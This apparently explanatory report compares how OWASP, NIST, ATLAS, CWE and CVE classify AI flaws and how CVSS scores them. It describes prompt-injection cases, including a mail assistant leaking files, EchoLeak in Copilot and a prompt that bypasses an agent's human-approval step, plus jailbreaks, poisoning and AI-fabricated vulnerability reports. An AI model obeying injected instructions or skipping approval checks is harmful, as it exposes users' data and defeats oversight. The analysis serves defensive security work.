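Experts' votes still largely decide the order, but OWASP (2026) announced on 2 September that the project had now also tested this expertise against thousands of real incidents. The announcement gives no weights, but Invicti, which quotes the full document, reports that the vote counted for three quarters and the incident data for one quarter. The project took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to classify.

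The vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten on incident data alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh.

The 75/25 split between vote and data does not obviously explain the published order. If OWASP had averaged ranks with those weights, prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which vote and data fully agree, so it was presumably second in both and would have scored 2, putting it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as vote totals, or adjusted the result by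 judgement.

OWASP attributes the shortage of prompt-injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which security teams know about the attack and work hard against it, so fewer successful cases reach the databases. This may be true, but the count can't establish it, because there would also be few incidents if the risk were small. Under-recording could also explain the shortage. Few AI vendors invite reports of AI vulnerabilities, and a flaw in a service that runs on the vendor's own machines may never get a public record. MITRE's advice to file most prompt injections as command injection could hide more of them, depending on how OWASP classified the records.

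In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, says that judgement and incidents match most clearly on excessive agency. This match makes the category's rise to third place easier to trust than prompt injection's continued first place. OWASP also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, for models that act through tools and keep memory between sessions. Invicti reports that the authors consider neither list complete without the other.

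### The mail assistant's leak in all five

It helps to break the mail assistant's leak into parts before looking for labels.

| Part of the leak | NIST | ATLAS | CWE | OWASP | AVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in an e-mail | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, indirect form | None, as CWE does not name attacks | Prompt Injection | No close match |
| The model fails to separate instructions from data | None | None | CWE-1427 or CWE-77, depending on the analyst | Part of Prompt Injection | No close match |
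| The assistant may send files to strangers | None | None | CWE-250 | Excessive Agency | No close match |
| The document reaches the outsider | Attack on privacy | Exfiltration | CWE-200, outside the AI view | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Security |
| The leak as a whole | None | A case study | None | None | A report |

NIST, ATLAS and OWASP agree closely about the hostile e-mail. CWE and OWASP agree about the permission, because MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for CWE-250, which covers programs that run with more privileges than they need. An analyst would still have to judge that the assistant never needed to send files to outsiders, which depends on the firm's work rather than the software.

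The worst fit is in the second row. NIST's report discusses why models confuse instructions with data, but it categorizes only attacks, so it has no label for the cause. CWE is meant to name causes, but its guidance leaves open whether CWE-1427 applies.

A firm using OWASP's labels could correctly record this leak three times, under the first, second and third risks on the list. A firm using CWE might record it as CWE-1427, CWE-77 or CWE-250, depending on whether its analyst blamed the model or the permissions. Nobody could meaningfully compare the two firms' annual totals, even if both had suffered the same attacks.

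Translation tables between vocabularies help only a little. According to Invicti, the 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE. The nine include two NIST documents on managing risk, but not the NIST attack taxonomy or AVID. OWASP uses "prompt injection" for both the attack and the weakness, so the term has to map to several entries elsewhere. A reader can't work backwards from a CWE number to a single OWASP label.

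### What makes a taxonomy usable

A taxonomy used for counting needs categories that don't overlap, a rule that gives each case one label, and instructions clear enough for different people to choose the same label. The categories in OWASP's list overlap, which is acceptable in a list of priorities. NIST's scheme can avoid overlap if an analyst counts along one dimension at a time.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tried to meet these conditions in 2026 with a taxonomy of jailbreaks. It covers only single-turn attacks, in which the user makes one attempt in one message. The taxonomy is a tree that divides attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, and every attack must belong to exactly one "leaf", or end point. MLCommons requires consistent rules for splitting each level and wants every category to be precise enough for testers to write attacks that fit it.

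It criticised earlier jailbreak tests for using informal collections of attacks, often grouping them by the harm that resulted, applying labels inconsistently and covering some families of attack much better than others. Two organisations could both report that they had tested for jailbreaks after trying quite different attacks.

Uneven coverage can greatly change a test's result. Suppose 5% of role-playing prompts succeed against a model, as do 50% of prompts that disguise a request in code. A test with 80 prompts of the first type and 20 of the second would have an overall success rate of 14%. With 50 of each, the rate would be 27.5%. Testers can't notice or correct the imbalance until they have sorted the prompts by type.

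The one-leaf rule causes problems when attackers combine tricks. If a prompt combines role-playing with a request written in code, someone has to decide which mechanism takes priority, and the count for the other will be too low. Sorting by mechanism is also limited because researchers often don't know why a jailbreak works inside the model, so in practice people classifying attacks will sort by the tricks they can see in the text.

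MLCommons describes its labels as deterministic, meaning that the same attack should always get the same one. The way to check is to have two people label the same attacks separately. Raw agreement flatters a taxonomy when one label is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders sort incidents into "prompt injection" and "other", each choosing "prompt injection" 70% of the time, and agree on 80% of cases. Chance alone would give 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 80% agreement is rather mediocre here.

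Neither MLCommons' announcement nor OWASP's gives a figure for agreement between coders. The omission matters more for OWASP at present, because a quarter of its ranking depends on how people sorted 6,639 incidents into overlapping categories.

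## Can a flaw in a trained model be given a CVE number?

The rules allow a flaw in a trained model to receive a CVE number, and at least one record seems to describe such a flaw. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, the Apple feature that unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face. Spring and colleagues note that Apple fixed the flaw by improving Face ID's machine-learning models, though it has released no details. Such records are rare, and specialists disagree about whether more of them would help.

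A CVE number identifies a flaw and also has official weight. When US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which only lists flaws that have CVE numbers.

### How a flaw gets a number

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are the organisations that assign CVE numbers. There were more than 530 by August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), up from about 120 in 2020. Many are software vendors, and others include open-source projects, research groups and national response teams. They work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August.

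The CNA with the most relevant scope, usually the product's vendor, decides first whether to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to number it or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, tells another CNA to assign a number. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder must use a dispute procedure. A researcher who has told only the vendor is therefore in a weaker position than one who has published the flaw.

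Under a condition added in the August version, a CNA loses first refusal unless it offers some way to request a number without accepting terms that would prevent its publication. An AI company that took such requests only under a non-disclosure agreement would probably not meet this condition.

Besides harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, the rules' definition of a vulnerability mentions any set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. That wording is broad enough to include a trained model's behaviour. Some of the more specific rules also matter here:

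- CNAs may not grant or refuse a number solely because of the type of technology, and the rules give AI and machine learning as examples.
- A flaw should get a number whether or not a fix exists.
- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
- A product that someone has altered to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, may count.
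- A product that was never publicly available should not get a number. If the firm with the leaking mail assistant had built it only for its own staff, the flaw would normally go unnumbered, whereas the same flaw in an assistant on general sale could qualify.
- A CNA that still cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number.

A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in English and cite a public source other than itself. It should also give the affected and fixed versions. The rules do not require a severity score.

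CVE-2026-78379 easily meets these requirements. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, software for AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step in which a person approves code before the agent runs it. Versions before 0.8.5 have the flaw, and users should upgrade. Although this is an AI product, the faulty approval step was in ordinary code, so Amazon could repair it and say which version contained the repair.

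### What would happen if model flaws got numbers

Spring and colleagues followed two hypothetical cases through the six stages of vulnerability management. In the first, CERT/CC's note about networks trained by gradient descent gets a CVE number, which makes the training algorithm the vulnerable product. In the second, the number goes to particular trained models of two person detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. They called this hypothetical record "CVE-tee" because researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that stopped both detectors from detecting the wearer.

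**Discovery** would change little. The academics who had published more than 1,900 papers on attacks of this sort since 2014 would count as vulnerability researchers. But every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner defended it, so every new model would be released with open CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues thought this might be a useful warning.

**Report intake**, in which analysts sort and rank reports, would be harder. Under CVSS, analysts score a reasonable worst case, which can be severe for an algorithm or a general-purpose detector because people can use it almost anywhere, including in a car. The gradient-descent flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, in a trial, and Spring and colleagues expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9. They suspected that CVSS was at fault. Either way, analysts cannot use the scores to decide what to do first if nearly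 all of them are critical.

**Analysis** means finding the cause and a countermeasure. Whether a record describes a particular model or gradient descent in general, nobody could say which lines of code to change, but a record about a particular model allows much more specific advice. For example, a site that relies on one of the fooled detectors could make everyone wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, since a pattern that fools infrared cameras is harder to make than a printed T-shirt.

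**Coordination** means getting the information to the people who need it. Vendors rarely reveal which algorithms or models their products contain, so a coordinator would not know whom to contact. Researchers might also stop releasing their models if they saw a CVE number as damaging to their reputation.

Academics usually publish attacks on models without warning anyone, while security researchers usually give the vendor time to prepare a fix before disclosing a flaw. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that these customs would conflict, but they declined to predict how the conflict would end.

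Customers are responsible for the **response**. Scanning tools identify a program's version and look up its known flaws, but they are unlikely to detect a vulnerable algorithm or model, so customers would have to keep their own lists. Often there would be no patch. Many organisations require staff to promptly fix flaws that have CVE numbers, but staff could not comply if nobody knew how. At most, the number might give customers a better idea of how many vulnerable systems they run and a reason to reconsider whether they need them all.

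Spring and colleagues also checked whether CERT/CC, itself a CNA, could have given its gradient-descent note a CVE number. The rules of the time favoured doing so. Under those rules, each product that used a shared function insecurely needed its own number, unless there was no secure way to use the function, in which case one number covered them all. Nobody knew a secure way to train a network by gradient descent, so the flaw would get one number. MD5, an algorithm that computes digital fingerprints of files, was a precedent. It has a CVE number because people can make two different files with the same fingerprint.

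Several of the paper's authors and CERT/CC's analysts still felt that the flaw belonged in CWE, partly because nobody owns gradient descent and so nobody is responsible for repairing it. The paper makes no final recommendation, but it suggests that CVE numbers would give machine-learning researchers and security staff a reason to talk to each other. That benefit is rather indirect, since the CVE system is meant to get flaws fixed.

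### Should the number go to the model or the application?

The objection about ownership is weaker for a trained model, which usually has an owner and a version. NVIDIA nevertheless argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that giving a model a CVE number is nearly always a mistake. It sorts most proposed model CVEs into flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical properties that come with machine learning. It would give CVE numbers to the first group, use supply-chain safeguards for the second, and leave the third to application designers.

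NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended task of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property. It also suggests asking whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, because a network that misreads a stop sign is applying its parameters as trained, and any model that attackers can access without restriction is open to similar attacks. Issuing a CVE would only repeat that models are susceptible to known kinds of attack.

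NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application that passes on a hostile query, because the database works as designed. It allows one exception, for deliberate poisoning that puts a backdoor into particular weights, because the poisoned file is a distinct, trackable object.

The argument against numbering general susceptibility is strong. But a type of flaw being common doesn't settle the matter, since buffer overflows are common too and each one gets a number. They are worth numbering separately because programmers can fix them separately. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can fix a flaw in one model independently of the rest, as Apple apparently did with Face ID.

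The SQL comparison also has a weakness, because language models have no equivalent of the dependable repair for SQL injection. Under the rule about shared functions, the choice between one number and many depends on whether there is a secure way to use the model. Each careless application should get its own number, as NVIDIA wants, if limiting an application's permissions enough can make it secure. But if no application can safely let a model read strangers' text, the underlying function should get a single number. That number might stay open for years, and nobody could tell from it which product to change.

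Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security firm Zafran, makes the case for some kind of identifier. Without one, findings end up scattered across blogs and separate advisories, security teams can't easily tell which reports are duplicates, and scanners have no defined target to search for. Zafran sells tools for managing security exposures, so it has an interest in more of them being trackable, but the problem is real. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* similarly argues that poisoning and evasion fall outside the CVE system and that existing arrangements for sharing information need to cover them. Neither argument shows that the identifier has to be a CVE number.

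Suppose a bank runs the second release of a freely downloadable model. Someone publishes a short text that reliably defeats that release's safeguards, but the third release resists it. The bank needs to know which release it has and whether to upgrade, and a CVE record has fields for this information. The case therefore seems to pass NVIDIA's test of usefulness. But a slightly reworded text might defeat the third release too. The rules let a CNA treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability, so one persistent flaw could receive a long series of CVE numbers, each with a "fixed" version hardly safer than the last.

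### Where the CVE programme draws the line

The CVE Program's AI working group grew out of a few informal meetings in 2024. On 21 August, the program's Board asked whether it should have voted on the group first, and requested a charter (CVE Program, 2024). By January 2025, the group was drafting a document on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get CVE numbers (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

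That work became a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The Board discussed a draft on 1 October 2025. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the group took a general position close to NVIDIA's, that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The draft covered prompt injection and flaws in how programs load model files. Board members wanted clearer guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

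Keller describes the group's early thinking on prompt injection more specifically. An injection that only gets past a detector would generally not qualify for a number, but one that causes a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data, could. This is a vendor's second-hand account, but it fits the current rule on imperfect detection. That rule comes from the programme itself, and CNAs have to take it into account whatever happens to the playbook.

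Under this test, a leak like the mail assistant's could get a CVE number if the assistant were a public product, because a confidential file reached an outsider. EchoLeak, a prompt injection in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, got one. The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline probably would not, because Amazon's researchers got past classifiers that nobody expected to be perfect. Eligibility depends on the type of harm, not its size, so a trivial data leak can qualify even when a jailbreak that worries a government does not.

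### How many AI flaws have numbers?

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, looked at about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. A system of AI agents, some proposing classifications and others criticising them, sorted the records into three groups, then matched the records about attacks on AI to NIST's taxonomy. The counts below are approximate and come from applying Maugeri's percentages to the total.

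| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not about AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Flaws involving attacks on AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

Two thirds of the AI-related records concern traditional flaws in the software used to build and run AI. Records involving attacks on AI itself became more common from 2024, but some of NIST's categories still had few records.

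The abstract gives no error rate, a serious omission when the groups are so small. If the agents had mislabelled 0.5% of the ordinary records as attacks on AI, they would have produced about 630 false entries, almost as many as the group contains. They could also have missed real cases, because many CVE descriptions are short and omit whether a model was involved. Maugeri recommends adding the full advisories and using more advanced models.

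Fluency Security (2025), a vendor, counted far fewer AI-related CVEs: four in 2024, all prompt injections, and thirteen in 2025 by the time it wrote. Most of the gap probably comes from what each source counted as AI-related. In spring 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that its working group was considering a proposal to add AI tags to records. If used consistently, the tags would let people identify AI-related records without guessing from the descriptions.

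### The flood of flaws that AI finds

In 2026 AI tools have been finding flaws in ordinary software faster than people can process the reports, which has been a much bigger problem for the CVE programme than how to number flaws in models. A memory error in a web server is not an AI vulnerability just because a model found it, but the report goes to many of the same overworked people who would have to assess a flaw in a model.

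CNAs published 48,171 CVE records in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, counted 18,247 in roughly the first 15 weeks of 2026, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. Gamblin forecast 70,135 for the year. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, had predicted 50,000 in February. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 by August.

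More records don't necessarily mean more danger. Gamblin told a forum in July that the CVE programme exists to name flaws, and that the total grows partly because more organisations are reporting them. At the same forum, Ben Edwards of the security firm Empirical Security said he saw signs of recent growth in CNAs' publication data, but warned against relying on anecdotes about AI (CVE Program, 2026). People must still review findings before they become records, so the count depends on how much reviewers can handle as well as how much AI finds.

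Some participants at the forum said reviewers were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Many were duplicates, and some cited files or functions that did not exist in the software. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described submissions with fabricated evidence. Crude fakes were becoming less common, but the newer reports could look professional and still be wrong, so they took longer to reject. These accounts may not be typical, since they come from people who chose to attend a forum on the subject, and a minority of them had seen no meaningful change.

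The rules that keep vendors from hiding real vulnerabilities can also let invented ones into the database. If an overloaded vendor doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to people who know the product less well. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told the forum that CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws that no other CNA covers, may have to decide on incomplete technical information. If they are still unsure, under the rules they should assign a number. A CNA can reject the record later, but by then customers may have spent time looking for a flaw that doesn't exist.

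The second check on records has weakened too. In April, NIST decided that the NVD would analyse only priority records, and in August it asked for outside ideas. For non-priority records, customers must rely more on what the CNA supplied, which may not include a severity score. Mistaken labels, such as the prompt-injection label on the IBM i record, are also less likely to be noticed.

The CVE Program has responded partly by giving AI companies a formal role. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading developers, for an initial six months, number flaws that their models find in other organisations' software. A person must validate each finding, and the developer must supply reproducible evidence. The developer may not number flaws in a product whose vendor is already a CNA. It must notify any other vendor, and can assign a number itself after 72 hours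 if no other CNA has done so. Developers are also asked to propose a fix where feasible, which should help maintainers who receive more reports than they have time to handle.

The pilot leaves the ordinary rules in place for flaws in the developers' own models. Those rules give a vendor that is a CNA for its own products the first decision on whether to assign a number. An AI company with both roles could therefore comply with the rules while numbering hundreds of flaws in other people's software and declining to number a jailbreak of its own model.

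## How does the standard severity score work, and does it suit attacks on AI?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns an analyst's judgements about a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10. It works reasonably well for attacks on AI that steal data, because these resemble ordinary breaches. But it has no suitable category for attacks that make a model produce harmful text, and the score barely reflects how often an attack works. Even with ordinary software, experienced people often score the same flaw differently.

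FIRST, the association of incident-response teams, owns CVSS and released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023. Version 3.1 is still common, and it is the version used in the published scores for EchoLeak, the prompt injection in Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

### How an analyst describes a vulnerability

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sets out eleven base metrics for version 4.0. Five concern how hard the vulnerability is to exploit, and six concern the damage.

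| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must get around built-in defences | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on how the system happens to be set up or running | None, Present |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
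| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None, Passive, Active |
| VC, VI, VA | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system | None, Low, High |
| SC, SI, SA | The same losses in other systems | None, Low, High |

Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information. Integrity means the information is trustworthy and nobody has changed it without permission. Availability means the system keeps working.

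The analyst writes the chosen values as a "vector", a string of abbreviations. Take a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a system's data, without an account, an obstacle or anybody's help. Its vector starts with AV:N and AC:L, because the attack comes over a network and has low complexity. VC is High, and the other eight metrics are None.

FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that readers can see where the number came from.

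The base metrics describe a reasonable worst case. Customers can adjust the score with a threat metric, which records whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and with environmental metrics, which describe their own systems. Leaving these blank gives the same score as reporting that attacks are already happening and that the data at stake is highly important. Supplemental metrics, such as whether attackers can automate the attack, add information without changing the score.

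### How the vector becomes a number

The scores in version 4.0 come from experts' rankings. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, each containing vectors of roughly equal severity, and experts compared vectors from different sets. FIRST used the comparisons to put the sets in order, decided where in that order each severity band begins, and spread each band's sets across its range of scores. Low runs from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 to 10.

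To score one vector, the calculator takes four steps:

1. It finds the vector's set, using groups of related metrics. AV, PR and UI form one group, for example.
2. It looks up the set's score, which is the score of the most severe vector in the set.
3. For each group, it takes the gap between that score and the score of the next set down, and multiplies the gap by how far the vector lies towards the bottom of its own set.
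4. It subtracts the average of these amounts and rounds to one decimal place.

The example vector belongs to a set with a score of 8.8. It lies three steps below the most severe vector in that set, because integrity loss is None instead of Low (one step) and availability loss is None instead of High (two steps). That is roughly two fifths of the way down, and the next set scores 8.0, so the vector loses about 0.3 on this group. It loses nothing on the three other groups that have a lower neighbour. The average loss over these four groups is a little under 0.1, so the score is 8.7.

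### EchoLeak's two scores

EchoLeak worked much like the attack on the mail assistant. When the recipient of a hostile e-mail later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could follow the instructions hidden in the e-mail and leak private data. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection in a production system, meaning the victim did not have to click anything.

GCVE (2025) reproduces the record for CVE-2025-32711, which has two version 3.1 vectors, one from Microsoft and one from the NVD. That version has no Attack Requirements metric. It also has only one set of impact metrics, plus a Scope (S) metric, which records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that has the flaw.

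Both vectors describe an attack over a network (AV:N) that has low complexity (AC:L) and needs neither privileges (PR:N) nor user interaction (UI:N). Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about Scope and about integrity:

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (S) | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | High |
| Integrity (I) | Low | None |
| Availability (A) | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

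FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* assigns a number to each value and combines the numbers in a formula. The exploitability part is the same for both vectors:

8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

For impact, High counts as 0.56, Low as 0.22 and None as 0. The formula first combines the three losses:

*L* = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

When Scope is unchanged, impact is 6.42 × *L*. The NVD's values give *L* = 0.56, an impact of 3.6 and a total of 7.5. When Scope is changed, impact is 7.52(*L* − 0.029) − 3.25(*L* − 0.02)¹⁵, and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08. Microsoft's values give *L* = 0.657, an impact of 4.7 and a final score of 9.3.

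Neither disagreement alone would have made the flaw Critical. Changing only the NVD's Scope value gives a score of 8.6, and changing only its integrity value gives 8.2.

The record doesn't explain the difference, but the NVD may have had less information. Microsoft's one-sentence public description mentions disclosing information but not altering it. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026), an analyst rejected a changed Scope for another company's flaw because nobody had identified a security boundary being crossed. Microsoft knew whether Copilot had crossed such a boundary, while the NVD had to judge from outside the company.

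Microsoft's full vector adds three optional values, including ones recording that an official fix exists and that no exploit is proven, which reduce EchoLeak's score to 8.1. A reader could therefore defend three different scores for EchoLeak under the same version of CVSS.

Neither Microsoft nor the NVD has published a version 4.0 vector for it. Translating the NVD's reading into version 4.0 gives the example vector above, which scores 8.7. Version 4.0 drops Scope, but analysts still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST counts a database that serves only one smart speaker as part of the speaker. Copilot draws on mailboxes and documents that other programs also use, so an analyst could treat them as separate systems and record a high loss of confidentiality there too. That would raise the score to about 9.2.

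User Interaction is also debatable. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, point out that FIRST's examples for version 3.1 count merely visiting an infected web page as interaction. By that standard, asking Copilot a question could count too, which would lower the NVD's score from 7.5 to 6.5. Version 4.0 has a Passive value for such involuntary interaction, and using it would lower the 8.7 to 7.1.

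The metric is still useful because it captures a real difference between EchoLeak and an earlier Copilot flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier attack, which put stolen data in a link and needed the victim to click it. Microsoft learned of that flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July.

Short public descriptions make such differences hard to check. Two flaws in Copilot's BizChat feature became public on the same day in August 2025 with identical descriptions. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists one with a score of 6.5 (*CVE-2025-53774*, 2025) and the other with 8.2 (*CVE-2025-53787*, 2025). A customer can't tell from the descriptions why the second scored higher.

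### Where the metrics fit AI badly

**Attack Vector** is easy to score for chatbots, but it does little to distinguish one attack from another because almost every attack arrives over a network. It is harder to score when someone puts stickers on a stop sign to fool a car. FIRST reserves the Physical value for attackers who touch the vulnerable system, and this attacker touches only the sign. Network, Adjacent and Local don't obviously fit either.

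Attack Complexity can't be used to record that a prompt injection works three times in ten, because FIRST says the metric covers defences that an attacker must get around, not the number of attempts. The nearest fit is Attack Requirements. FIRST's examples for that metric include a race condition, where an attack depends on lucky timing inside a program and may need several launches. A model's random choice of words is arguably similar.

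That metric has only two values, so an attack that works three times in ten gets the same value as one that works three times in 10,000. If attempts are independent, ten tries succeed at least once 97% of the time in the first case and about 0.3% of the time in the second. An analyst might reasonably treat the first attack as reliable and record no special requirements. The value should depend on how many tries the attacker can make, which CVSS leaves out.

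CVSS is also unclear about how to treat the attacker's knowledge. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly and the target system well, but also to rate attack complexity as High if the attack needs a secret specific to the target. A commercial model's parameters could count as assumed knowledge or as a secret, so two analysts could score the same white-box attack differently.

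**Privileges Required** is easier to apply. FIRST doesn't count an account that attackers can open themselves as a privilege, so most attacks through a public chatbot need none.

**The impact metrics** fit attacks on AI worst. A stolen document is plainly a loss of confidentiality, and a misread stop sign is fairly easy to treat as a loss of integrity. A jailbroken chatbot that explains how to make a weapon is harder to classify. The explanation usually isn't anyone's private data and may be accurate, no one has altered any records, and the chatbot keeps working. An analyst who applied the definitions literally could choose None for every impact, which gives a score of 0. Under version 3.1, with Scope unchanged and the exploitability metrics at their most severe, the score is 5.3 if the analyst calls it a low loss of confidentiality and 7.5 if they call it a high loss of integrity.

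CVSS 4.0 lets customers record danger to human life, but only where they can predict that exploiting the flaw may injure someone. This suits a car that misreads signs better than it suits a jailbreak, where any injury depends on what somebody later does with the text. CVSS also has no metric for capability gain, which the dispute over Fable 5 was largely about. AI-specific scores such as AIVSS, and the new jailbreak scales, are meant to fill some of these gaps.

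### An attempt to score 56 attacks

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests CVSS and three alternatives on 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. DREAD averages five ratings out of ten, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. OWASP Risk Rating combines estimates of likelihood and impact. SSVC uses a decision tree to recommend how urgently to act.

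Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) chose the values, and the researchers averaged the results. They also reviewed the systems' reasoning and sometimes questioned it. For example, Llama 3.2 first answered that jailbreaks required user interaction because the attacker interacts with the chatbot. It changed its answer when the researchers explained that the metric covers only people other than the attacker.

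The table gives the published scores for every type except white-box jailbreaks.

| Attack type | CVSS | DREAD | OWASP Risk Rating | "Immediate" under SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box jailbreak | 5.4–8.2 | 6.6–7.8 | 3.0–3.8 | 6 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 5.9–9.3 | 6.2–8.0 | 1.9–4.4 | 7 of 8 |
| Evasion | 5.9–7.5 | 6.2–7.6 | 2.0–3.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Model extraction | 6.8–8.6 | 6.2–8.0 | 3.4–3.8 | 8 of 8 |
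| Membership inference | 6.8–8.6 | 5.6–8.0 | 3.1–4.2 | 6 of 8 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 5.3–9.3 | 5.8–7.8 | 3.7–4.9 | 7 of 8 |

The OWASP figures use a different scale, so they can't be compared with the other columns. Three CVSS scores for jailbreaks don't match their vectors. By the version 3.1 formula, two scores of 7.2 should be 5.8, and the 5.4 should be 3.7.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the schemes barely distinguish between attacks. The clearest support comes from individual metrics that gave nearly every attack the same value, and so can't help anyone rank them. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. Under SSVC, 53 had a proof of concept, meaning that someone had shown the attack working but there was no sign of criminals using it.

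The overall CVSS scores support the conclusion less well, because they run from Medium to Critical, and correcting the three errors widens that range. Even similar scores wouldn't prove that a scheme had failed, because the attacks might be about equally severe, and the study has no independent measure of their severity. Scores could also be similar because researchers had published all of these attacks, which makes a proof of concept very likely for each, and because averaging three sets of answers tends to remove extremes.

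A more basic problem is that the study scores methods of attack, but CVSS is meant for vulnerabilities in particular systems. The same prompt injection does little harm in a chatbot that writes poems and a lot in one that can open payroll files. The scorers had to imagine an application, and they may not all have imagined the same one.

The researchers checked their method on nine ordinary CVEs that people had already scored. The models reproduced the CVSS vector exactly for seven of them, but the SSVC answers for only one. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original assessments. But the flaws dated from 2014 to 2019 and their CVSS scores were public, so the models may have seen the vectors during training. The check therefore provides little evidence that the models can score something new.

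The jailbreak results show how hard the impact metrics are to apply. All eight black-box jailbreaks were rated Low for confidentiality loss. For integrity loss, three were rated None, two Low and three High, although all eight are meant to get past a model's safeguards.

### Do people agree about ordinary software?

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score common software flaws under version 3.1. Each person scored four flaws from written descriptions. The researchers focused on three metrics that experts had told them were troublesome.

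Participants were least consistent when rating Scope. On each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, about 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. One participant said that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses". Participants also split 58% to 42% on User Interaction for a flaw in which a website runs hostile code whenever somebody visits it. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious document triggers, about 60% classified the attack as local and 40% as a network attack.

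Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Overall, 51 of the 118 individual ratings (43%) changed, even though the flaws and their descriptions had stayed the same.

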